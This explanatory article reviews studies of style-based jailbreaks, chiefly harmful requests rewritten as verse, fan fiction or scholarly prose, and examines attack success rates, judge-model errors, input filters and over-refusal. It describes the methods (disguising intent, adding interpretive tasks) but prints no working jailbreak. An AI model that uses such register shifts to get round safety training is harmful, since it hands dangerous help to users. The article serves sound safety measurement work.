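# Does fluency in a style or genre weaken a language model's safety behaviour?

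## What does it mean for fluency to weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help in defrauding someone or building a weapon. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain prose but answer it when a user rewrites it in verse, scholarly language or technical jargon. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put 1,200 harmful requests to 25 models of that year, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, once in prose and once in verse. In prose, 8% of the answers counted as unsafe, compared with 43% in verse.

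Verse is a register, meaning a way of using language tied to a setting or tradition, as are legal prose, slang and academic writing. One possible explanation for the result is that models are good at verse, and that this fluency somehow weakens the refusal. The idea has a human counterpart in what psychologists call processing fluency, the ease a person feels when taking in information. But a poem also uses different words from a prose request, is often longer and less clear, and may ask for something extra. Any of these differences could also explain the result.

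In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a wide range of writing, and picks up most registers as a result. Developers then train it on examples of requests with good answers, so that it follows instructions, and adjust it towards the answers people prefer. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes this later training as standard procedure, and refusal as one of its intended results. Safety training is the stage that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers meant safety training to prevent. A request in dialect or with bad spelling counts as a jailbreak if it has that effect, even if the user isn't trying to trick the model.

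### Three senses of fluency

"Fluency" can mean at least three things in this debate, and a claim that is plausible under one meaning may be untenable under another.

Skill is how well a model understands and writes in a register. A model that can turn a bus timetable into a correct sonnet without changing the departure times has skill in sonnets.

Familiarity is how common or predictable a text is, given what the model was trained on. "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" is very familiar, because after "preheat the" only a few words are at all likely. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

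$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means predictable text.

Polish is how well formed a request is. For example, "Could you tell me how to repot a fern?" is more polished than "how do i repott fern".

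Each of these can easily occur without the others. Hardly anyone writes villanelles about parking regulations, so such a poem is unfamiliar and has high perplexity, but a strong model has the skill to produce a decent one. The misspelt question about the fern lacks polish, but no current model would have trouble understanding it. It may even be familiar, since the web is full of hurried typing. A sentence from a seventeenth-century will can be well formed but unfamiliar, and a weak model may misread it.

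Bisconti and colleagues observed that instructions got through more often in verse than in prose. If familiarity weakened refusal, the reverse should happen, because plain instructions are presumably far more common in training data than the same instructions in rhyme. Polish gives little reason to expect either outcome, because the prose and the verse can be equally well formed. Skill is the sense of fluency that appears to fit, though fitting one result is only weak evidence for it.

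### Why an attack success rate is not a refusal rate

Most of the evidence comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe. The judging usually falls to a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. It is natural to read an ASR of 43% as "the model refused 57% of the time". That reading is wrong, because a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer with nothing harmful in it. So long as the judge never mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer,

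$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{judged harmful} \mid \text{no refusal}).$$

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests written in technical prose and 60% of those written in an obscure verse form. When it does answer, the judge labels 90% of the technical answers harmful, but only 30% of the answers to verse, because the model often fails to follow the poem. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% for technical prose and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% for verse. The model refuses equally often in both, so the gap comes only from how useful its answers are, which depends on its skill with the style. Skill can therefore raise the ASR without weakening refusal. Someone who saw only the two ASRs would wrongly conclude that safety training holds up much better in verse.

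*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a real case close to this. It tested two prompt conditions on four models and found refusal rates of 23.6% and 23.7%. Harmful answers made up 50.5% of all replies in the first condition and 65.8% in the second. Because the refusal rates were nearly equal, the whole 15-point gap comes from what the models wrote when they did not refuse. Counting only those replies, the harmful shares work out to about 66% and 86%.

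The two factors can also offset each other. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score that gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is. They then ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had tried to train it not to refuse, so that a lower score would reflect worse answers rather than refusals. The jailbreaks that did most to stop GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's marks on harmless exam questions. Many of these jailbreaks encoded the request in unusual ways, so the pattern may be weaker for ordinary registers that a model handles well. Still, it shows how an ASR can hide a loss of safety. If refusals fall from 60% to 40% while the harmful share of answers falls from 60% to 40%, the ASR stays at 24%.

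Bisconti and colleagues tested models on harmful requests written as poems. Their rubric marks a reply safe if it vaguely discusses the poem as a metaphor, even though such a reply isn't a refusal. They nevertheless treat a low attack success rate as a sign that the model refuses. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, gave no unsafe answers to their 20 hand-written poems. It may have refused them all, or it may not have understood some of the requests, a possibility they raise for small models.

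Studies define "refusal" differently. Xie and colleagues count any reply without substantial help as a refusal, even one that opens by agreeing to help. That definition is sensible for measuring risk, but it doesn't separate failing to understand a request from being unwilling to help, and a question about fluency requires that distinction.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies count a request as a success if any one of many attempts works, while others allow a single attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ = 1% and $K$ = 392, the number of samples per request in one method they examined, that probability is 98%. A study that tried ten poems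 but only one prose version of each request would find a large apparent effect of verse even if verse made no difference.

### Where a refusal comes from

An apparent refusal can come from three places. An input filter, separate from the model, may stop the request, the model itself may decline, or an output filter may block a reply the model has already written.

Jordan (2026) separated the three in the measurement appendix to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of a persuasion technique. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, most of them harmless, to six commercial models in August 2026, and used the status codes returned with each reply to see which layer had acted. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the input filter stopped 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790, so about half of what a benchmark would have recorded as Opus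 5's refusals came from the filter. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labelled benign.

The imbalance is greater still on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that tests for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The filter blocked 17.4% of these prompts and Opus 5 declined a further 6.2%, so almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter. Other models had far fewer blocks: 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, 38 and 19 for two Gemini models, and none at the input stage for GPT-5 mini or Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

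An input filter is usually a separately trained classifier. If a poem gets past it because its training data contained few poems, the main model's skill in verse has nothing to do with that step, though it may well affect the quality of the answer that follows. Bisconti and colleagues queried every model under its provider's default settings, which is the right choice for learning what users can obtain. For commercial models, however, this doesn't show which safeguard the verse got past. Researchers can run open-weight models on their own machines without any filter, so experiments on those models give clearer evidence about the model itself.

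A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Jordan took the non-harmful prompts that each model had refused and sent them to it four more times. Between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares are rough because they depend heavily on how one treats replies on which the judges disagreed. Still, they suggest that a small difference between two registers could be noise if each request is tried only once.

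### What a judge model can get wrong

The crudest way to detect refusals is to search for stock apologies. Jordan compared this method with the verdicts of two judge models. Phrase matching overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges) because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It understated Opus 5's rate (7.0% against 11.5%) because that model declined in a conversational tone that the search missed. The style of an answer can therefore distort the measured refusal rate even when the style of the request stays the same.

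Judge models do better than phrase matching, and careful design helps. Jordan used two judges from companies other than the target model's, and told them to label the content of each reply and ignore its framing. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, the two judges gave the same label to 89 replies, and a human reader agreed with that label on 81. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it an answer. The reader was an author of the study who couldn't see the judges' labels, so this is a useful but modest check.

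How much do a judge's errors matter? Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of requests that get a harmful answer, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured rates of harm are 60% and 46%, because the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. Similarly, a judge whose error rates differ between verse and prose can create a false gap in measured harm between the two registers or hide a real one.

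Some judges miss more harmful answers when those answers are written as stories. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had another model retell them as stories. The human labels stayed the same. The judge that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% as stories. Another judge, WildGuard, went from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful answers, so the HarmBench judge's 24-point increase represents 12 answers. A request in a literary register may well get a literary answer, and a judge with this weakness would then understate the effect of the register.

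Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to eight judges. The judges counted between 38.4% and 61.4% of the answers as not refused, and between 1.0% and 24.8% as harmful compliance. Much of the spread in harmful compliance came from three small judges, which tended to label a compliant answer as evasive when it was framed as fiction. Among the other five, the range was 12.2% to 24.8%, still a twofold difference. Refusal was the steadier measurement, which is another reason to report it separately.

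Judges also err in different directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four of them against human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three small chat models acting as judges caught 6%, 17% and 65%. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges performed only slightly better than chance, and concluded that many published rates are too high. Their test was harder than usual because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals that most judges get right. The result therefore doesn't show that judges in general perform near chance. Together, the two studies suggest that ASRs from different studies can't be compared directly, and that a comparison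 of registers within one study is more reliable, provided someone has checked the judge in each register.

### Rival explanations and five predictions

Suppose the measurement is sound and a model really does refuse less in some register. Fluency is then one candidate explanation among several.

- Mismatched generalization: the model's abilities extend to registers that its safety training did not cover.
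- Competing objectives: another trained goal, such as following the user's instructions about form, outweighs refusal.
- Missing trigger words: the rewriting removes words whose presence raises the chance of refusal whatever the request means.
- Hidden meaning: metaphor or jargon makes the harmful purpose harder to recognise.
- An added task: the request now also asks for interpretation or composition, and the model responds to it as an exercise of that kind.

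Skill plays a part in some of these, which tends to cause confusion. A model that could not read verse could not give a harmful answer to a request in verse, so mismatched generalization requires some skill. Skill is therefore a precondition for the harm, but more skill does not necessarily mean less refusal, because a developer could in principle extend safety training to verse and leave the skill unchanged. The fluency hypothesis is the stronger claim that fluency itself lowers the chance of refusal. If it is right, five things should be true.

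1. Models refuse polished requests less often than clumsy ones. Mismatched generalization leans the other way here: if safety training consists mostly of tidy prose, misspelt requests are the ones it fails to cover.
2. Models refuse less in the registers they handle better. Testing this takes a separate measure of skill, from harmless tasks in the same register, and a count of refusals that leaves out the quality of the answers.
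3. A change of register moves more capable models more. A rising ASR would not be enough to show it, since a stronger model also decodes more requests and answers them better.
4. Training a model in a style weakens its refusals in that style. The relevant method is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples should be harmless, and refusals should fall more in the trained style than elsewhere, because a fall across the board would point to general damage.
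5. The effect survives when vocabulary, clarity and length are held fixed. If missing trigger words or hidden meaning were the whole explanation, it would vanish. This is the most telling of the five and the hardest to test, because a register consists partly of its vocabulary, and a legal clause stripped of legal words is no longer much of a legal clause.

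## Do models refuse less when a harmful request is written as verse?

Most of the evidence on verse comes from one research group, Icaro Lab, which links the company DEXAI with Sapienza University of Rome. In the group's first study, published in November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues found an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% in prose and 43% in verse. A rise that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it is much less certain that the verse caused it, because the requests changed in other ways when they became poems.

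### How the study worked

The researchers wrote 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. The requests concerned cyberattacks, manipulation of people, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control, which here means helping an AI system to copy or alter itself without its operators' permission. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers, which gave 500 answers.

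For a larger test, the researchers took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The requests are split evenly among 12 categories of harm, such as defamation, privacy and violent crime. The user seems skilled in the subject in half of them and unskilled in the rest. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, rewrote each request as verse in a single pass, with five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The researchers discarded the under 1% of results that had drifted out of their original category. They then gave every model both versions of each request once, which produced about 60,000 answers. Because the same requests appear in prose and in verse, a difference in subject can't explain a gap between the two.

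Three judge models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. As a check, five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 of the answers. The paper reports strong agreement between the people and the judge models, but it gives no figure and doesn't separate prose from verse. The second omission matters more, because the judge models may make different errors on verse than on prose.

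The measured rates also depend on the labelling rules. An answer counts as unsafe if it gives harmful instructions or merely goes along with a harmful request. The paper describes its labelling as conservative and its rates as a probable lower bound. That may be right overall, but counting answers that merely go along with a request raises the rates.

### Results by provider

The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) that Bisconti and colleagues report for each provider. The last column is the average across each provider's models, calculated from their individual results on the 20 hand-written poems.

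| Provider | Prose (1,200 requests) | Verse (same requests) | Change in points | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | +62.15 | 92% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | +56.91 | 88% |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% | +55.87 | 80% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% | +48.76 | 87% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% | +46.15 | 75% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | +38.19 | 70% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | +23.11 | 40% |
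| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | +6.95 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | +3.12 | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | +34.99 | 62% |

The rise appears in all 12 categories of harm, from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy, and in 24 of the 25 models. For six of those 24, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, it was under 10 points. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse, or from about 27 answers to about 7. Verse had a large effect on most of the models, but the word "universal" in the study's title is too strong.

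On the hand-written poems the results run from 20 unsafe answers out of 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for GPT-5 nano. Here the models that resisted the machine-made verse did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 9 of the 20 poems, and Claude Opus 4.1 to 7. (The body of the paper puts the Claude models at 45% to 55% on these poems, but its table puts them at 10% to 45%. The figures here follow the tables.)

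The differences between providers count against the simplest version of the fluency hypothesis. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 presumably handle verse at least as well as Mistral Small 3.2 does, yet their ASRs on the machine-made verse were 6% and 5%, against 65% for Mistral Small. So a model can be skilled in verse without giving many harmful answers to it. Bisconti and colleagues found that the provider predicted a model's vulnerability better than its size or capability did. Safety training is one obvious difference between providers, and input filters are another. Filters are a less likely explanation for the ASR of only 9% in verse for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights.

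Models that resist verse may not resist other literary forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by the same group, reports how often a jailbreak written as a story succeeded on 26 models. The success rate averaged 47.5% on Anthropic's models, compared with under 35% for the hand-written poems, and ranged from 35% to 57% on OpenAI's. Even the models that resisted rarely pointed out the story's harmful content, so the authors suspect that these models refused out of general caution.

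These figures are all attack success rates, and the poetry study doesn't count refusals separately, so how much refusal fell is unknown. Part of the rise from 8% to 43% may come from changes in what the models wrote when they answered, not from fewer refusals, though it would be surprising if that explained all of it.

### Where "up to 18 times" comes from

Press reports and later papers often repeat the claim that verse raised the attack success rate by "up to 18 times". That figure comes from the paper's abstract. The introduction gives "up to three times" instead, and the paper explains neither number. Across all the models, the success rate was 43.07% for verse and 8.08% for prose, a ratio of about 5.3. The highest ratio for any provider was 9.8, for Qwen.

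Only one entry in the results has a verse-to-prose ratio near 18. Qwen3-max went from 2.93% in prose to 55.44% in verse, a ratio of 18.9, so the famous figure of 18 is probably the result for the most extreme of 25 models.

Ratios like this depend heavily on how small the prose rate is. Qwen3-max gave about 35 unsafe answers to 1,200 prose requests. If the judges had labelled 20 more of those answers unsafe, the ratio would have dropped to about 12, although the ASR in prose would have risen by less than two points. Gpt-oss-120b, one of the safest models in the study, had the second-highest ratio (10.9). The change in percentage points is a better measure of how much harm verse adds.

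Bisconti and colleagues also compare their 35-point rise with the 20-point rise that MLCommons measured for its own collection of jailbreaks. The comparison is loose because MLCommons used a different evaluator and its ASR in plain prose was already 20%. The researchers use it only to check the direction of the effect, and it can't support much more than that.

### Did the verse cause the rise?

Bisconti and colleagues write that they changed only the style of the requests, and they conclude that style alone can get round safety mechanisms. Supporting that conclusion requires comparing each poem with a prose version that matches it in everything except the verse.

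The paper gives no rate for prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems. Their 62% isn't directly comparable with the 8% for benchmark prose, which comes from different requests on different subjects. The subject clearly matters, since the six poems about cyberattacks averaged 78% and the three about manipulation averaged 44%. Many questions about computer security have legitimate uses, so models may well answer a good share of the cyberattack requests in prose too.

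A later paper, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), comes close to making the missing comparison. It studied one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. Its smaller dataset has 20 pairs, each with a poem and a prose request that share the same intent, on the same four subjects as the hand-written poems. Human labellers judged seven of the 20 answers to verse and six of the 20 answers to prose unsafe.

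Twenty pairs are far too few to establish that verse has no effect, even though the totals are close. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 32, so the style could be harmless or dangerous. The totals also don't show how many requests drew a different verdict in verse. With totals of seven and six, it could be as few as one or as many as thirteen.

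In this small comparison, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 30% of the 20 prose requests, but to only 10% of the benchmark's prose requests. If the true rate had been the same in both sets, six or more unsafe answers out of 20 would occur only about 1.4% of the time. So the model probably answers these 20 requests fairly readily however they are written. If the same is true of the poems in the first study, then 8% is the wrong baseline for the 62%, and verse contributed less to that result than the 54-point gap suggests.

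Sorokoletova and colleagues don't say whether their 20 poems are the ones used in the first study. They may not be, since Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, gave unsafe answers to 70% of the first study's poems, twice the rate of Qwen3-14B in this study. The team ran Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, which may also have contributed to the gap.

The benchmark requests give a much firmer result. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prose requests (10.44%) and to 563 of 1,200 requests rewritten as verse (46.92%). Judge models labelled the answers and people then checked all of them, so the higher rate for verse, at least on this model, is unlikely to come from a judge misreading answers to poems.

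But what had the rewriting changed? The same paper reveals two differences besides the verse.

One difference is length, as the verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones. A longer request surrounds its harmful part with more harmless text, and it may also give the model more to work with when it answers. Neither effect depends on skill in verse. *Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests in the styles of online fan fiction. It found that, after controlling for whether a prompt was in one of those styles, longer prompts were associated with a higher ASR on seven of eight models and a lower one on the eighth. Within the fan fiction prompts alone, though, extra length made no clear difference over most of the range. Without a long prose condition, we can't tell how many of Qwen3-14B's 36 extra points came from length.

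The other difference is whether the rewriting concealed the request. Sorokoletova and colleagues print the instruction they gave DeepSeek-R1, which asked it to conceal the request as well as put it into verse. The first paper describes a change of style with no added obfuscation. Both papers used the same benchmark, the same rewriting model and sample poems as a guide, so their instructions were probably the same or nearly so, although this is unconfirmed.

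Concealment is a more serious confound than length for the claim about style. Poems can be explicit, as many old ballads are when they announce a murder in the first verse, and prose can be evasive. When a request is both turned into a poem and disguised, either change, or the two together, could explain a rise in harmful answers. Veiled prose might have produced just as many. The later paper's experiments, which removed poetic devices one at a time, suggest that the loss of explicit vocabulary matters more than rhyme.

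An experiment to separate these causes would compare open prose, veiled prose, open verse and veiled verse, all of similar length. The first study didn't test veiled prose or open verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried something close to both on 30 pairs, by moving the explicit terms out of the prose and into the poems, and found that this swap changed which answers were safe. But they don't give a separate count for the swap or mention matching the prompts for length. The large set shows that verse, concealment and extra length together raise the ASR a great deal on most of the models tested.

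Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, raised a version of this objection before the later paper appeared. The first study treated all poetry as one category and did not control for metre, rhyme or the complexity of the wording, so its result might reflect complexity or novelty rather than verse itself. Queiroz suggested a comparison with experimental prose, which is unusual but isn't verse. If strange prose worked as well as poetry, verse would be only one example of a broader weakness, and an explanation based on models' skill in poetry would be much less convincing.

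Queiroz also objected that the first study was circular, because a language model wrote the 1,200 poems and language models judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the author, a judge and one of the models tested. DeepSeek's models showed the largest rise in ASR of any provider, possibly because verse written by a DeepSeek model is especially familiar to them. But if familiarity were the main cause, DeepSeek-R1 should have had one of the largest rises. Its ASR rose by 54 points, less than that of Qwen3-32B, Kimi K2 or any of the three Gemini models.

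### The unpublished poems

Bisconti and colleagues didn't publish their poems, so nobody outside the group can check how closely the poems match the prose versions. The researchers give safety as their reason and print a harmless poem about baking instead. Within days, the security specialist Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a November 2025 post on his blog Schneier on Security, and called on them to release their data.

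There is a serious reason to withhold the poems, since a working one is a ready-made jailbreak. But withholding them mainly weakens the claim that verse itself causes models to refuse less. The paper concedes that turning a request into verse shifts its meaning slightly. If other researchers had both the prose and verse versions, they could judge how large that shift is, how well each poem hides its purpose, and whether the poems ask for anything that the prose doesn't. They could also test plain-prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems, which would take almost no effort.

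The team warned the companies before publication. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Bisconti said that only Anthropic replied, to say it was reviewing the findings. Meta declined to comment.

### A verse test by another group

The fan fiction study, published by Luo and colleagues in June 2026, gives partly independent evidence about verse. Its main finding is that fan fiction styles drew harmful answers more often than six older kinds of jailbreak, one of which was poetry.

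In the poetry condition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded for 20% of requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 15% from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The first study had found success rates of 67% for the same model on machine-made verse and 100% on hand-written poems. On these figures alone, the first study's result appears not to have replicated.

Luo and colleagues ran their two largest models on only a small subset of the requests. For Gemini, that subset appears to have been 10 requests from HarmBench and 20 from JailbreakBench. Its published rates for the six older jailbreaks are all multiples of 10% on HarmBench and of 5% on JailbreakBench, and its average over those six fits the same counts. The two verse figures would then be 2 successes out of 10 and 3 out of 20, or 5 out of 30 together. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%, which is still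 far below 67%, so chance in a small sample can't explain the whole difference.

A more likely reason is that the two studies tested different things. In the first study the request was a poem, while in the second, judging by the description of the poetry condition, the model had to answer in a sonnet. Fourteen lines of strict verse leave little room for usable detail, and one of the second study's four judges scores answers partly on how specific they are. A model could therefore agree to the request and still write something too vague to count as harmful.

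The judges may also have missed many successful jailbreaks. A person reviewed 200 answers without seeing the automatic labels. Of the 100 that the judges had labelled as failed jailbreaks, the reviewer labelled 48 as successful. Those answers came from the fan fiction prompts, so the judges' error rate for sonnets is unknown, but Gemini's true jailbreak rate could be considerably higher than 17%.

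The study has no plain-prose condition either, so its poetry figures can't show whether verse made any of the models more or less safe. They do show that "verse" covers several different tests, and that the same model's results can differ widely between them.

### Does better verse draw more harmful answers?

If skill were behind the effect, good poems would probably work better than bad ones. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the first study, suggested as much in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). He said the poems the team wrote themselves were more effective than the machine-made ones, and joked that better poets might have reached a 100% success rate. None of the team specialised in writing poetry.

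The hand-written poems averaged 62% and the machine-made poems 43%, but this comparison has the same flaw as the one with prose, because the two sets contain different requests. The sets overlap most clearly on weapons. The seven hand-written poems listed under that subject averaged 53%, compared with 45% for the machine-made poems in the benchmark's weapons category. That gap is 8 points instead of 19, though the individual requests still differ. Much of the hand-written poems' apparent advantage may therefore come from their choice of subjects.

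Luo and colleagues come closer to a real test by running each of their older jailbreaks twice, once in its original form and once after GPT-5.4-mini had polished the prompt and brought it to the length of the fan fiction prompts. The table shows the poetry results, averaged across the two benchmarks and weighted by the number of requests in each. Five of the eight models came out in 2026: the two Qwen3.5 models, the two Gemma 4 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

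| Model | Requests | Original poetry prompt | Polished, length-matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 290 | 16% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 290 | 11% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 290 | 65% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 290 | 67% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 290 | 45% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 290 | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 17% | 17% |

The polished version did 5 to 19 points better on all six smaller models. This agrees with the prediction that models refuse polished requests less often than clumsy ones, but the support is weak because polish and length changed together. A clearer prompt may also have produced fuller poems without changing how often the models refused, and the study doesn't report a separate refusal rate for this condition.

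Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no change, and successful attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 6 to 3. With 30 requests each, both results are weak evidence. Luo and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a filter that reacts to long inputs, because it often returned nothing in response to their fan fiction prompts. If they are right, the fall has more to do with length than with the quality of the verse.

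The differences between model families are much larger than the effect of polish. On the original poetry prompt, with the same requests and judges, the Gemma 4 models gave harmful answers about two thirds of the time and the Qwen3.5 models less than a sixth of the time. In the 2025 study, Google's and Qwen's models were almost equally vulnerable to verse. The newer Qwen models may have had better safety training, or they may just be worse at fitting harmful detail into a sonnet. Counting refusals and testing how well each model writes harmless sonnets would help distinguish between these explanations.

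## Do technical, scholarly and artistic registers have the same effect?

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026), from the same team as the poetry study, tests five other literary and scholarly styles. It also starts from AILuminate, the MLCommons set of harmful requests. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrote the requests as cyberpunk tales, bureaucratic prose, hermeneutics (the scholarly interpretation of texts), scholastic theology (the formal argument of medieval universities) and stream of consciousness. The benchmark has 7,047 items. Across 31 models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.84% on the original requests. On the rewritten ones, it ranged from 36.83% for stream of consciousness to 64.68% for scholastic theology.

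Verse therefore isn't the only form with a large effect. Queiroz had suggested comparing poetry with experimental prose, and stream of consciousness is close to that. Its 37% is not far below the 43% that the earlier study found for machine-generated verse, although the two studies tested mostly different models.

### Results by model and provider

The paper gives two overall rates for the rewritten items, 55.14% and 55.75%. The first is the combined rate on all of them. The paper doesn't explain the second, but it matches the plain average of the 31 models' individual rates, which counts every model equally. The second figure can't include the original requests, because their low rate would pull it below 55.14%. The combined rate gives more weight to models with more scored answers. Gemma 4 31B and Seed 2.0 Mini, which both had high rates, seem to have had fewer scored answers than most,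 which would lower the combined rate slightly. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it explains why the paper gives the gap between original and rewritten requests as 51.3 points in one place and 51.9 in another.

On the rewritten items, Anthropic's models had the lowest rate of any provider (16.73%), followed by MiniMax's single model (29.24%). OpenAI and Qwen were both about 42%, and several providers were above 65%. Moonshot AI's rate rose the most, by 72.5 points. Rates for individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

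A provider's average can hide a wide spread. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had rates of 30% and 23%, while OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had 56% and 60%. (The paper's list of models also includes GPT-5.4 nano, for which it gives no results, and leaves out MiniMax M2.7, for which it does.)

The results for particular kinds of harm rest on small samples. Most of the percentages for weapons are multiples of 1/45, so each model probably answered about 45 rewritten requests about weapons and roughly 700 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers about weapons, but with about 45 requests each, their true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 8%.

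Five models appear under the same names in this study and the poetry study, which allows a rough comparison of their ASRs. In the table, the first two columns come from Bisconti and colleagues and the third from Galisai and colleagues.

| Model | Prose | Machine-made verse | Five humanities styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
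| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

All five models did worse on the humanities styles than on verse, and the gap was widest for gpt-oss-120b, which had resisted verse well. As with the same group's story jailbreak, resistance to verse didn't carry over to other forms. But the two sets of requests differ in more than style.

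### What changed besides the style

Each rewritten item combines a text in one of the five styles with an instruction to analyse or interpret it. The text conceals the harmful goal, and the interpretive task leads the model back to it. Galisai and colleagues designed the items this way to exploit gaps in safety training as well as a competing objective. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it means no item changes only the style.

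The benchmark doesn't include the same interpretive task with a text in plain modern English that hides its goal equally well, so its results can't show how much the styles contributed to the ASR of about 55%. A similar ASR on the plain text would mean the styles contributed nothing, while an ASR of 10% would mean they contributed a great deal.

The same problem affects the ranking of the five styles. Each style has its own interpretive task, so the 28-point gap between scholastic theology and stream of consciousness may reflect the tasks rather than the styles. One task might call for a more practical answer than another. The study also doesn't report refusals separately, so it's unclear whether models refused stream-of-consciousness requests more often or answered them less usefully.

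The judging may have widened the gap in unsafe rates between original and rewritten requests. Three judge models voted on each answer and were told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. A long interpretation of a theological argument leaves much more room for uncertainty than a flat refusal of a plain request, so this rule probably raised the unsafe rate more for rewritten requests than for originals. The paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the judges. All three judges were also among the models tested, and one of them had rewritten the requests.

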